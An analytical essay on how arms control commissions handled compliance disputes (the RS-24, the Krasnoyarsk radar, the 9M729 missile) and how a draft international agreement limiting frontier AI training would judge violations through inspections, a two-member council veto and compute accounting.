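Under START, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission had to work out many of the details of missile inspections. In May 2007, for example, the two sides recorded in a statement that Russia had given a demonstration at one of its bases to confirm that its SS-25 missile did not carry more warheads than the treaty attributed to it (U.S. Department of Defense, *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXX*, 2007). Sometimes the parties agreed on a practice without resolving the legal question behind it. In an earlier statement, also published by the U.S. Department of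 Defense, the United States set out how many SS-25 canisters its inspectors would measure each year, "without prejudice to the U.S. legal position" on the treaty's inspection rules.

On 29 May 2007, six days after the statement about the demonstration, Russia first tested the RS-24, a version of the Topol-M that carried several warheads. As Podvig and Woolf explain, the Topol-M was the only intercontinental missile Russia was then producing for its land-based forces. Its older multiple-warhead missiles were wearing out, so the number of warheads on its land-based missiles was about to fall sharply. START banned adding warheads to an existing type of missile, so Russia needed the RS-24 to count as a new type. A new type had to differ substantially, for example by having a launch weight at least 10 per cent higher or lower, but the RS-24 was essentially identical to the Topol-M.

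Russia tested the missile before START expired in December 2009, though observers had expected it to wait. Podvig (2007) wrote that the missile had probably sealed the treaty's fate.

The commission dealt with it in two statements on 5 December 2007, which the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXXI* (2007) reproduces. Russia explained that it had converted a Topol-M test launcher for the RS-24 by replacing cables and boxes of equipment, and it promised to mark the launcher with paint. American inspectors were monitoring everything that left the Votkinsk factory, where Russia built both missiles. To help them tell the missiles apart, the RS-24's canister would have a removable front section, painted red, and a four-digit number on its left side. The United States replied that its inspectors needed no additional procedures.

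These statements are about how to recognise an RS-24 "prototype". They contain no ruling that the missile met the treaty's definition of a new type. But by agreeing to count its launcher separately from those of the Topol-M, the United States accepted Russia's label in practice.

Podvig and Woolf present the episode as a success for the commission. They argue that even strict rules proved flexible because both governments wanted to avoid a dispute. They also write that, by all indications, both governments knew the missile could be considered a violation. In 2007, the Jamestown Foundation's *New Russian Missiles May Reveal Intent of East-West Partnership* was more critical, calling the new name a "loophole" for getting around the treaty.

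The paint solved a problem for the inspectors but did not make the RS-24 a different missile. The legal problem went away because Washington chose not to press it. Critics can fairly question the value of a warhead limit that Russia could satisfy by painting a red box. In Washington's defence, Russia was determined to maintain its number of warheads, and a formal accusation might have put the inspections at risk without stopping the missile.

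### What a commission cannot do

None of these commissions had its own investigators. In the silo case, American intelligence had to test the Soviet explanation, and in the shelter case, the Soviet side had only the Americans' word that the shelters were meant to protect against the weather. Article XIII made providing additional information voluntary, so a government could decline to explain itself.

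The commissions could not end an argument by vote or ruling, so a deadlock lasted until political leaders settled it, as Gorbachev did in 1989 when he agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. Governments could also bypass a commission, as the United States did when it first raised the 9M729 missile through other diplomatic channels. A commission cannot meet with only one government present, so Russia could halt the New START commission's work by staying away.

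## Whether public findings help or hurt the joint talks

Officials and analysts disagree about whether publishing a finding makes it more or less likely that the two governments will settle the dispute.

### The case for publishing

The argument for publication has four premises:

1. A joint commission meets in private and acts only by agreement, so an accused government can deny a charge there for years at little cost.
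2. Publication raises the cost. Allies, independent experts and legislators can judge the charge for themselves, and a government that wants another treaty has to care whether they believe it.
3. Legislators approve treaties and pay for the weapons that might offset a breach, so they need to know about violations.
4. An administration that has staked its reputation on a treaty has a reason to accept a weak explanation, and if the talks stay secret nobody outside will know.

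Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary under Reagan, held much of this view. In March 1985 he told a reporter that the Standing Consultative Commission was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities", whereas "the problem is violations" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*). Perle also argued, with support from Reagan's chief arms adviser, Paul Nitze, that the Carter administration had resolved its concerns only by accepting what the Soviet Union had done. Two years later, Dewey (1987) complained in *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that the United States had taken violations to the commission "with minimal results" and that the commission's records were still closed to Congress. Spring and Dodge renewed the argument in 2012, when they asked Congress to demand firmer findings and a plan for acting on them.

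The premise that public charges put pressure on the accused government needs the most evidence, because that government may instead conclude that nothing will happen to it. By March 1985 the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of 14 violations, with varying degrees of certainty, and had not responded to any of them. Pentagon officials wanted "offsetting violations", the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted Moscow to clear up the old charges before it got a new agreement, and the State Department preferred to write clearer treaties. Colin Gray, a member of Reagan's advisory committee on arms control, thought the government should not negotiate new agreements until it had a policy on cheating.

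### The case against

Opponents of publication point to the commission's record in the 1970s, when each government dropped a disputed practice without admitting that it had been wrong. They argue that after a public accusation, stopping looks like a confession. The accused government is also likely to publish charges of its own, so that it does not appear to be the only cheat. The accuser has less freedom to compromise too, because a president who has told voters that the other side cheats can hardly accept a partial remedy. The technical experts then have little left to discuss, because both governments care more about who backs down than about what a weapon can do.

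The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling lamented in 1985 that arms negotiations had become "mostly a public exchange of accusations". Everard quotes him in *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration* to support the argument that public charges made it harder for the commission to resolve them. Everard notes that the commission signed no agreements during Reagan's first term. He also cites the arms control analyst Gloria Duffy's account of the SS-25 missile dispute, in which the United States apparently just accused the Soviet Union and told it to end the programme, and the Soviet side offered no information that might have helped.

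Publishing findings can also create domestic pressure for harsher ones. In late 1985 the Republican senator Steve Symms, in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, asked Reagan to upgrade two findings about Soviet missile defences to unqualified violations. He wanted the result made public before Reagan's summit with Gorbachev.

Recent critics are milder. Podvig and Woolf object less to publicity itself than to the American habit of discussing the 9M729 dispute outside the treaty's commission. The Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich replied to their paper in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, where he credits Russia with keeping its own complaints at "the appropriate technical level".

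Everard's chronology only partly supports his argument, because the commission was in trouble before the public reports began and could still reach agreement afterwards. The new Reagan administration postponed the March 1981 session until late May while it debated whether to keep using the commission at all. In September 1982 the two sides deadlocked there over the SS-16 missile. In February 1985 the administration publicly reported a probable violation involving air defence equipment tested together with missile defence equipment. That June the two sides agreed on a narrow common understanding about such operations. According to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, a set of negotiating instructions from 1988, the understanding applied only while certain missiles were in flight, and Washington still objected to two related practices.

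### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

Article VI of the ABM Treaty required new radars for early warning of missile attack to stand along the edge of a country's territory and face outward. A radar in the interior could follow warheads as they passed overhead and guide interceptors to them. Large radars also take years to build, so the negotiators expected them to be the slowest part of any nationwide missile defence. Restricting their location would give each side plenty of warning that the other was building such a defence.

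An agreed statement attached to the treaty restricted large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically from a fixed bank of antennas. It exempted radars used to track objects in space or monitor compliance with treaties. Exempt radars could be built anywhere, so whether a large radar in the middle of Siberia was legal could depend on its purpose.

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. Dewey writes that the site had gone undetected for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look there.

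The Soviet Union was building an early-warning radar to fill a north-eastern gap in its network. Krasnoyarsk was an easier and cheaper place to build than a legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, which had harsh weather and no infrastructure for construction. Two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later wrote that Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff had chosen the site, largely because of cost. Michael Krepon retells their account in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) and adds that the planned cover story, that the radar was for space tracking, was "not entirely false".

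In 1983 the United States asked for a special meeting of the commission to discuss the radar, and the Soviet side refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting*. The commissioners discussed the radar later that year. Their exchange is known because someone in the administration gave the *Washington Times* a secret report, which Gertz (1985) describes in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

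General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, said the radar violated the rule on location and asked the Soviet Union to stop building it until the two sides had resolved the dispute. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge groundless and said the radar would track objects in space, including manned Soviet spacecraft during launch and landing. Ellis answered that a radar in that position, facing that way, could not detect those launches or landings. He added that it closely resembled radars the Soviet side had itself identified as early-warning radars, and that it filled an obvious gap in their coverage.

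Moscow had therefore settled on its denial before the first public finding in January 1984. But the talks had also been subject to publicity. On 5 August 1983, within weeks of the discovery, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* described the radar's dimensions and called it a violation.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration published its finding that Moscow was breaking the ABM Treaty, and it stated the finding more firmly a year later. Podvig and Woolf point out that the charge was politically useful. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend American territory against missiles. The treaty did not allow such a defense, and evidence of Soviet violations helped him answer the plan's critics.

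The first year of publicity did not persuade the Soviet Union to resolve the American complaints. In February 1985 Reagan told Congress that Moscow had neither explained nor corrected its conduct satisfactorily on any of the issues in the 1984 report. Moscow had answered that report with countercharges. When another American report came out in December 1985, the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed it as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*.

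One Soviet countercharge concerned new early-warning radars in Texas and Georgia. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* noted that this charge was weak because both radars were on the edge of American territory. The Soviets had a stronger complaint about Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, where the United States was replacing old early-warning radars with large phased-array ones, because neither site is on American territory.

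Washington replied that the treaty restricted only radars deployed after 1972. Both sites were older, so it argued that the exemption covered the sites themselves, not just the equipment there in 1972. American negotiators could also point out that the Soviet Union had claimed the same right to modernise its own early-warning radars. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit, but Moscow never managed to trade it against Krasnoyarsk.

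**Doubts inside the intelligence agencies.** The Pentagon stressed that the radar could become part of a nationwide missile defence, directing interceptors towards incoming warheads. This charge was separate from the one about location and more alarming, but the evidence for it was thin. In January 1985 British officials gave Washington a preliminary report that called this role "unlikely" and the space-tracking explanation "plausible", according to Gelb (1985), in *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar*. Some American intelligence experts agreed, noting that there were no interceptors nearby and that the radar had no protection against attack.

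Even these sceptics thought the radar's most likely purpose was early warning. Senior officials replied that an early-warning radar so far inland made little sense, because it would lose about 6 of the 22 minutes of warning before a submarine-launched missile hit. They did not know how much the Soviet government had cared about saving money.

The CIA's Robert Gates told a senator in writing that radars of this kind were "potentially quite vulnerable" and that analysts disagreed about how well this one would suit a missile defence. Gordon (1986) reported the answer in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* and noted that the CIA still considered the radar a violation. In June 1986 an internal CIA report correctly explained the radar's purpose and why it was in the wrong place, but the government did not declassify the report until 2000 (Hoffman, 2010, *The Glasnost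 Tours*). For years, the public heard more about the frightening explanation than about the correct one. The legal charge did not depend on either explanation, since an early-warning radar in the interior broke the treaty whatever else it could do.

By the time of the 1987 visit, some Soviet officials privately accepted the charge. Vitaly Katayev (1986), a defence official on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote in a December 1986 note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because it faced inward. In public, the Soviet government still maintained that the radar was for space tracking.

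In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to take three members of Congress, with American experts and journalists, to the radar site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. The visitors concluded that the radar's location and direction conflicted with the treaty and that it would not be much use for tracking satellites. They also largely agreed that it was unsuited to directing a missile defence. These findings contradicted part of each government's public case. Soviet representatives in the commission later had to concede that the radar was not much use for tracking satellites.

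That October Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction of the radar would stop for a year. Shultz replied that only dismantling it would be enough. In November the Soviet ministers in charge of arms control advised their leadership to keep seeking American concessions in return for action on the radar.

The two governments reviewed the ABM Treaty in Geneva at the end of August 1988, and the review failed. The American delegation had orders to state the US position without negotiating and to avoid technical discussions. It was to demand that the Soviet Union demolish both radar buildings and blow up their foundations, and to refuse any concessions on the radars at Thule and Fylingdales in return. If the Soviet Union did not agree, the delegation was to warn that the United States might declare a material breach. It was also to tell the Soviet side that the commission's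 second regular session that year was unnecessary. These instructions support the claim that a public accuser stops looking for technical solutions, although by then the Soviet side had spent five years defending a false explanation.

The review ended without agreement. *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (Ifft, 1988) describes a private conversation between Ifft, an American official at the talks, and Yuri Roslyakov, a Soviet official. Roslyakov called the radar "a stupid mistake". He said that those responsible were dead and that Moscow could not accept a solution that humiliated Gorbachev, who was not to blame. Ifft answered that the United States could not appear to give something in return for the correction of a violation, and that a tough stand would be popular with American voters. He also reported that some members of his own delegation were "full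 of undisguised glee" at the failure.

Ifft suggested that the two governments prepare a Soviet promise to dismantle the radar alongside a joint statement saying something positive about the treaty. He also wanted to accept a Soviet proposal for criteria to distinguish missile defence radars from space-tracking radars, which would give Gorbachev "a small fig leaf" and prevent a repetition.

**The settlement of 1989.** Roslyakov had thought it might be better to wait for the next American president. But the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Suggest U.S. Role at Key Radar Station* reported that the demand for unconditional dismantling had support in both parties, including from Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate. Leading supporters of arms control, among them Robert McNamara, George Kennan and the chief ABM Treaty negotiator, Gerard Smith, had also publicly rejected the Soviet explanation.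 In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the radar was for early warning, that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and cost, and that it would dismantle the radar. Gorbachev confirmed the decision in a letter to President George H. W. Bush.

Publicity probably helped in one respect in this case. The evidence was easy to understand and persuaded Americans who distrusted Reagan's other charges, so Moscow could not expect a more sympathetic audience later. But the Soviet Union also had reasons to concede that had little to do with embarrassment. US officials had reportedly warned that the Senate was unlikely to approve START while the radar stood. Stefanovich adds that Moscow wanted to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty because withdrawal would have cleared the way for the Strategic Defense Initiative.

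The commission did not settle the dispute either. Graybeal and Krepon (1988) conceded this in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission*, the year before the settlement, although Graybeal had defended the commission in 1979. But the commission gave the two sides a place to test the Soviet explanation, which got weaker each time American experts answered it.

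### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission hardly met during the dispute that ended the treaty. According to Stefanovich, it did not meet between 2003 and 2016. Russia already had complaints of its own by 2003. In 1999 it objected that target missiles the United States used in missile defence tests resembled banned weapons. In the early 2000s it argued in the commission that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. The United States denied both charges. In Russia's view, the commission stopped meeting because the United States was not prepared to deal with them.

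American diplomats first raised concerns about a Russian cruise missile in 2013. In 2014 President Obama wrote to Putin about the American finding and proposed a meeting. That year the State Department also used its compliance report to accuse Russia of violating the treaty, but did not name the missile. The commission held its first formal meeting on the dispute in late 2016, more than two years later.

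The United States released the details slowly. In 2017 the State Department said it had given Russia "more than enough information" to identify the missile. Podvig and Woolf think Russia could almost certainly do so, but they write that the United States had not formally told Russia the missile's designation or exactly how it violated the treaty. The Trump administration named the missile as the 9M729 in late 2017. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, publicly described the violation.

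The alleged method depended on a distinction in the treaty. A country could test a sea-launched or air-launched cruise missile to any range from a fixed launcher on land, but it could not then test or deploy the same missile on a mobile land launcher. The United States believed that Russia had first flown the 9M729 to a prohibited range from a fixed launcher, and had then flown it from the truck-mounted launcher it would use in service, but only to distances below the ban's 500-kilometre threshold. On this account, no single test looked like a violation, and an observer could recognise one only by knowing that both sets of tests involved the same missile.

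Russia apparently insisted that they did not. Podvig and Woolf judge that the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical. The United States showed that evidence to some NATO allies, who supported its conclusion, but did not release it to Russia or the public. Stefanovich reports that Russian officials deny having seen it even in private, and he notes that intelligence has sometimes been mistaken or politically charged.

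Russia added a newer complaint that American missile defences on land used the MK-41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. Moscow argued that the United States could therefore load it with cruise missiles on land too. The United States denied any violation. Soon after the treaty ended, it tested a long-range cruise missile on land from a launcher of this type. Stefanovich thinks Russia's concern appears to have been justified. The test shows that this type of launcher could fire cruise missiles from land, but not that the United States had prepared its deployed missile defence launchers to do so while the treaty was in force.

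Each government demanded something the other would not give. According to Podvig and Woolf, the Obama administration was apparently ready to discuss a remedy only if Russia first admitted the violation, even if it called the violation inadvertent. Russia's leaders refused, saying they could not know what remedy would satisfy Washington without details of the charge. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach. In early February 2019 it gave notice of withdrawal, and the Russian Defence Ministry demanded that the United States destroy the systems Russia had complained about. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

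### How the two disputes differ

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Detected in July 1983 and in print by August; raised in the commission that year; public finding in January 1984 | Raised by diplomats in 2013; public finding in 2014; first commission meeting in late 2016 |
| Evidence shared | The United States argued its case in detail in the commission, and Americans visited the site in 1987 | The United States named the missile in 2017 and described the tests in 2018, but showed the evidence only to some allies |
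| Agreement on basic facts | Both sides knew where the radar was and which way it faced, and disputed its purpose | The sides disagreed on whether the missiles in the two sets of tests were the same |
| Wish to keep the treaty | Moscow wanted to keep the ABM Treaty and get START; Washington stayed in the treaty despite its missile defence plans | Both professed it; Russia had voiced reservations, and the Trump administration was sceptical of the treaty |
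| Outcome | The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar in 1989 | The treaty ended in 2019 |

In both cases the United States approached the other government before publishing a finding, and got a denial. The important difference is that the commission discussed the radar within months, but didn't discuss the missile for about three years. An earlier meeting on the missile might not have achieved much, since the United States was unwilling to show its evidence, but it would have tested whether Russia had an answer.

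Evidence probably mattered more than timing. A public charge puts pressure on a government only if other people can judge it. In the radar case, the central evidence was a building that Soviet officials could not move or deny and that American visitors could photograph. In the missile case, the public had to trust the United States about a link between two series of tests. Russia's denial therefore hurt its credibility less than the Soviet Union's had, at least with people not already inclined to believe Washington. The administration withheld the evidence to protect its intelligence sources, so it faced the disadvantages of an open accusation without putting much pressure on Russia.

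The verification rules made this worse, because Russia could not easily have used them to prove its innocence even if it was telling the truth. American inspectors had left Russia in 2001, and the rules covered the missiles of the 1980s, not the characteristics of new ones.

These two cases cannot show whether publication caused either outcome. Nobody can observe the same dispute without the publicity, and the disputes differed in almost everything else, including the leaders, the weapons and the state of relations. Governments may also publish because relations are already bad, in which case publicity and deadlock have a common cause. The RS-24 case has a similar problem, because Washington kept quiet about that missile after it had decided not to press the matter. Podvig and Woolf say they chose their cases as illustrations. The two cases do show that public accusations are not enough to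 produce a settlement and do not always prevent one, since the Soviet Union gave up the radar after nearly six years of accusations.

### Political commitment and a Russian reply

Podvig and Woolf conclude that the main factor is how committed the parties are to arms control as a way to address their security problems. A commission's technical work gives leaders more ways to settle a dispute but cannot make them want to settle it. In 1989 both governments wanted more arms control, and the United States had not left the ABM Treaty over the radar. By 2019, in their view, neither government was in a position to defend the INF Treaty, let alone resolve the dispute through dialogue. They also think Washington's firmness over the radar, though possibly excessive, probably helped save the ABM Treaty at the time and get the INF Treaty and START ratified.

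The conclusion is plausible, but it risks being circular if the settlement is the only sign of the parties' commitment. There is separate evidence for Krasnoyarsk. Gorbachev was seeking START for reasons of his own, and his government moved from a construction freeze in 1987 to an offer to dismantle the radar in July 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* explained that offer at the time as an attempt to hold the United States to the ABM Treaty. Evidence about Russia's intentions in the 2010s is weaker. Krepon suspects that the Russian General Staff wanted to regain missiles that Gorbachev had given up and that Putin agreed, but he calls this speculative.

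Stefanovich, a researcher at the Moscow institute IMEMO, accepts Podvig and Woolf's central conclusion but disputes parts of the history behind it. He says Russia did not invent its INF complaints "in response" to the American accusation, because those about target missiles and drones were more than a decade older. Podvig and Woolf acknowledge the earlier dates in a footnote, so he is mainly correcting their emphasis. The dates still matter for the argument about countercharges, because some of Russia's charges were unresolved complaints from a commission that had stopped meeting, and publication cannot have provoked them.

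He also denies that Russia was less than committed to the INF Treaty. He writes that abandoning it was never official policy, and that until early 2019 Moscow was looking for a technical solution but Washington showed little interest in one. Official statements are weak evidence of Russia's commitment, because a government secretly breaking the treaty would have made the same ones. But the American demand that Russia confess first is consistent with his claim that Washington was not looking very hard for a compromise.

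Stefanovich's other objection is to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, which the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union had admitted a violation and agreed to tear down the expensive Krasnoyarsk radar partly to keep the United States in the treaty. He thinks the withdrawal seriously undermined the arms control process by creating doubt about how long the United States would keep its commitments, though he does not call it a compliance issue.

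## Who would judge compliance under proposed AI agreements

No agreement limiting the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is in force. The United States and China, where most of that development takes place, have agreed only on smaller steps. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In late November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

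Only drafts specify who would judge violations of an AI agreement. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. It contains fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary on each. The researchers fear that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction, and they want states to stop anyone from building it until they know how to do so safely. They call the text illustrative and its numbers guesses, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

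### What the draft limits

The draft's central limits are on training, the computation that produces a model. It measures training in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, including all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
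| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |

The draft sets a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of existing models. Under these limits, the Chinese company DeepSeek could not train another model on the scale of its V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To make the limits enforceable, each country would have to declare every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it under monitoring. The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and in practice a training run might use half of that:

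16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At this rate, an undeclared cluster of the largest legal size would reach 10²² FLOP in just over a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years.

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers of chips, choose the methods of verification and coordinate inspectors. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee it. The Council would appoint the technical body's director-general, could recall them, and would set the budget. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council could take "proactive" decisions only by consensus.

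The director-general's one important power to act alone would be to change the limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would be dangerous. The limits may need to change quickly because better training methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a run of about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP would produce what now takes 10²⁴. After an emergency change, a country might be in breach of a limit that did not exist a week earlier. The new limit would lapse after the thirty days if either the United States or China withheld its approval.

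### From a suspicion to an air strike

Suppose American analysts suspect China of training a model above the limit in a hidden data centre. Some of their information would come from American intelligence, since the draft has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort and repeats the old arms control promise not to interfere with national technical means. More would come from the technical body, which would have to give both governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered. No other party would have this right. Chinese engineers might also come forward, because the parties would promise whistleblowers asylum and count any mistreatment of them as a violation in itself.

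The United States would notify China of its concern and send copies to the director-general and the Council. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to clarify the situation. Scher and colleagues took this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they think even five may be too long. The Standing Consultative Commission, by comparison, took up the unexplained Soviet silos more than a year after the United States noticed them.

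If Washington was not satisfied with the answer, it could ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council could have the technical body compile documents and hold closed technical sessions. It could also order a challenge inspection, but only by consensus. China would then have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

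If the Council found that China had violated the agreement, it could impose more monitoring, require China to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the draft's "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres.

However, Article XII would let any party take such action without the Council's recommendation, on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency it should come after milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. International law forbids the use of force in ordinary countermeasures, so the draft relies instead on the right of self-defence.

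A definition in Article II would make the evidence much easier to supply, because the parties would assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. The United States would not have to show what China wanted the model for. Credible evidence of a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in an undeclared data centre would be enough.

### A veto for the accused

The Council has only two members, the United States and China, so consensus requires both to agree. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own suspected site.

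The voting rule for findings is slightly less clear. The article on disputes has no voting rule of its own, so the general rule on consensus seems to apply. A finding that leads to sanctions or the loss of hardware looks like a "proactive" decision, although the draft doesn't define that term and a lawyer might argue otherwise. The text does not exclude an accused member from the vote, so on a plain reading a Council member could block the inspection, the finding and the penalty in its own case.

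The accuser would then have to rely on its own judgment, as in the nuclear treaties. Washington could not obtain a common finding against Beijing, but it would still have its intelligence, the technical body's data and a right to act under Article XII. The procedure is much faster than in the nuclear treaties, however, and the agreement expressly allows force at the end of it.

Countries without a seat on the Council would be in a weaker position. If the United States and China both suspected a third country, they could order an inspection and find a violation, and the accused would have no vote. A Council member could also shield an ally by withholding consent. A small country that suspected the United States or China would face the same veto, with less information and no realistic means of taking Protective Actions. The draft allows the Council to grow, but under a consensus rule each new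 member could also block a finding.

The veto also protects an accuser that is wrong. The Council is supposed to review every Protective Action, and it can treat an unjustified one as a violation. But if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre because of a mistaken accusation, it could veto the finding against itself. The other parties promise not to retaliate against actions that meet the draft's requirements, but China would certainly deny that the bombing met them, and the Council could not settle that dispute either.

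Scher and colleagues compare their Council to the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear safeguards, but that board can decide by vote, so an accused state cannot block a finding alone. The draft differs even more from the Chemical Weapons Convention, its model for challenge inspections. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. Under the draft, an inspection cannot begin until every member of its Council, including any accused member, has agreed to it.

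The veto would matter less in declared data centres, where inspectors, cameras or other monitoring would be present continuously and the technical body would pass the results to both governments without a vote. The veto would matter most at undeclared sites, where outsiders have the least information. A government that refused an inspection would look guilty, and others might count the refusal as evidence, but refusing would break no rule because the draft gives the government the right to withhold consent.

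### Why the authors leave so much to two governments

Scher and colleagues leave verification to the parties mainly because the United States and China lead the world in AI, no agreement would work without both, and each will insist on verification based on its own analysis. They therefore centralise only the functions they think need it, such as setting the limits, and leave each government as much autonomy as possible. They cite the INF Treaty and the START agreements as precedents for leaving verification to the parties.

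They also have a practical reason. The technical body would need its own spies, satellites and intercepts to detect a secret project, and they consider it unprecedented to give an international body enough of these to satisfy governments. States already have such means, and those that believe superintelligence threatens them have every reason to use them. With two separate efforts, one may also catch what the other misses.

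They defend the consensus rule on the grounds that governments could not easily loosen the limits under short-term pressure, because any change would need the agreement of the whole Council. That is a good argument for requiring consensus on amendments, but it does not show that an accused government should vote on its own case. The commentary on disputes describes the Council as the adjudicator of any party's concerns but does not consider the possibility that the accused party is a Council member.

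The proposed deadlines are meant to be short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they use force. The proposal also states that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" it considers necessary for its security. That is surely right, and it was also true of the nuclear treaties. Removing the veto from the text would not make either government obey a finding it rejected, and might keep both from signing.

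A less ambitious change to the draft might still help. It could let inspections go ahead automatically, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and keep the veto for findings and penalties. Each government would still judge its own compliance, but more of the evidence would come from inspectors both had accepted. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention another option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND. An agreement could define refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation, and the parties could presume that the refusing state was hiding something worse. They note that nuclear non-proliferation works similarly.

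The draft provides for little public disclosure. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, either at the start or "as soon as security permits". The public might therefore first hear of an accusation after a bombing. The director-general may release detailed test results if this might reduce the risk of extinction, subject to the usual veto. The draft does not provide for a regular public compliance report. Its articles would allow the United States to publish its own, though the inspectors would have to protect secrets they had learned on site.

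### Shared evidence and separate verdicts

Researchers on AI verification have paid more attention to how states could collect evidence than to who would rule on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. It does not address enforcement, but some of the methods it describes would give both governments the same facts, which the parties to the INF dispute never had.

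In the simplest method, international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. They could then check what the chips had been doing through "compute accounting", in which the operator records all the work done and the inspectors test the record by rerunning part of that work in a separate data centre that both governments trust not to leak secrets. If the results match, the inspectors can subtract those chip hours from the total and assess whether the remainder would be enough for a prohibited run.

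For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. At the rate used above, one chip performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 280,000 chip-hours, or 4 per cent of the total. If the inspectors could account for all but 200,000 chip-hours, the operator could not have completed a prohibited run there that month. If 400,000 were missing, the operator might have cheated or kept poor records. Both governments would accept the figure, but each would still have to decide whether it indicated a violation. The calculation also covers only one site for one month, and a violator could spread a run over several sites or months.

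Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each provide evidence of compliance:

1. security features built into the chips
2. taps on the network between chips
3. sensors that measure, for example, the use of electricity
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Both sides could trust evidence from the first three if both had examined the equipment. A state can collect national intelligence without anyone's permission, but other countries find it hard to check, a problem the United States faced over the 9M729 missile.

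A state could begin using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence almost immediately, but the technical layers of verification need considerable research before they could resist a government trying to defeat them. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on people's testimony and secret sources. Baker and colleagues suggest a joint decision in one case, where a verification device could also be used to enforce the rules, for example by switching off chips. Several parties would have to approve that use.

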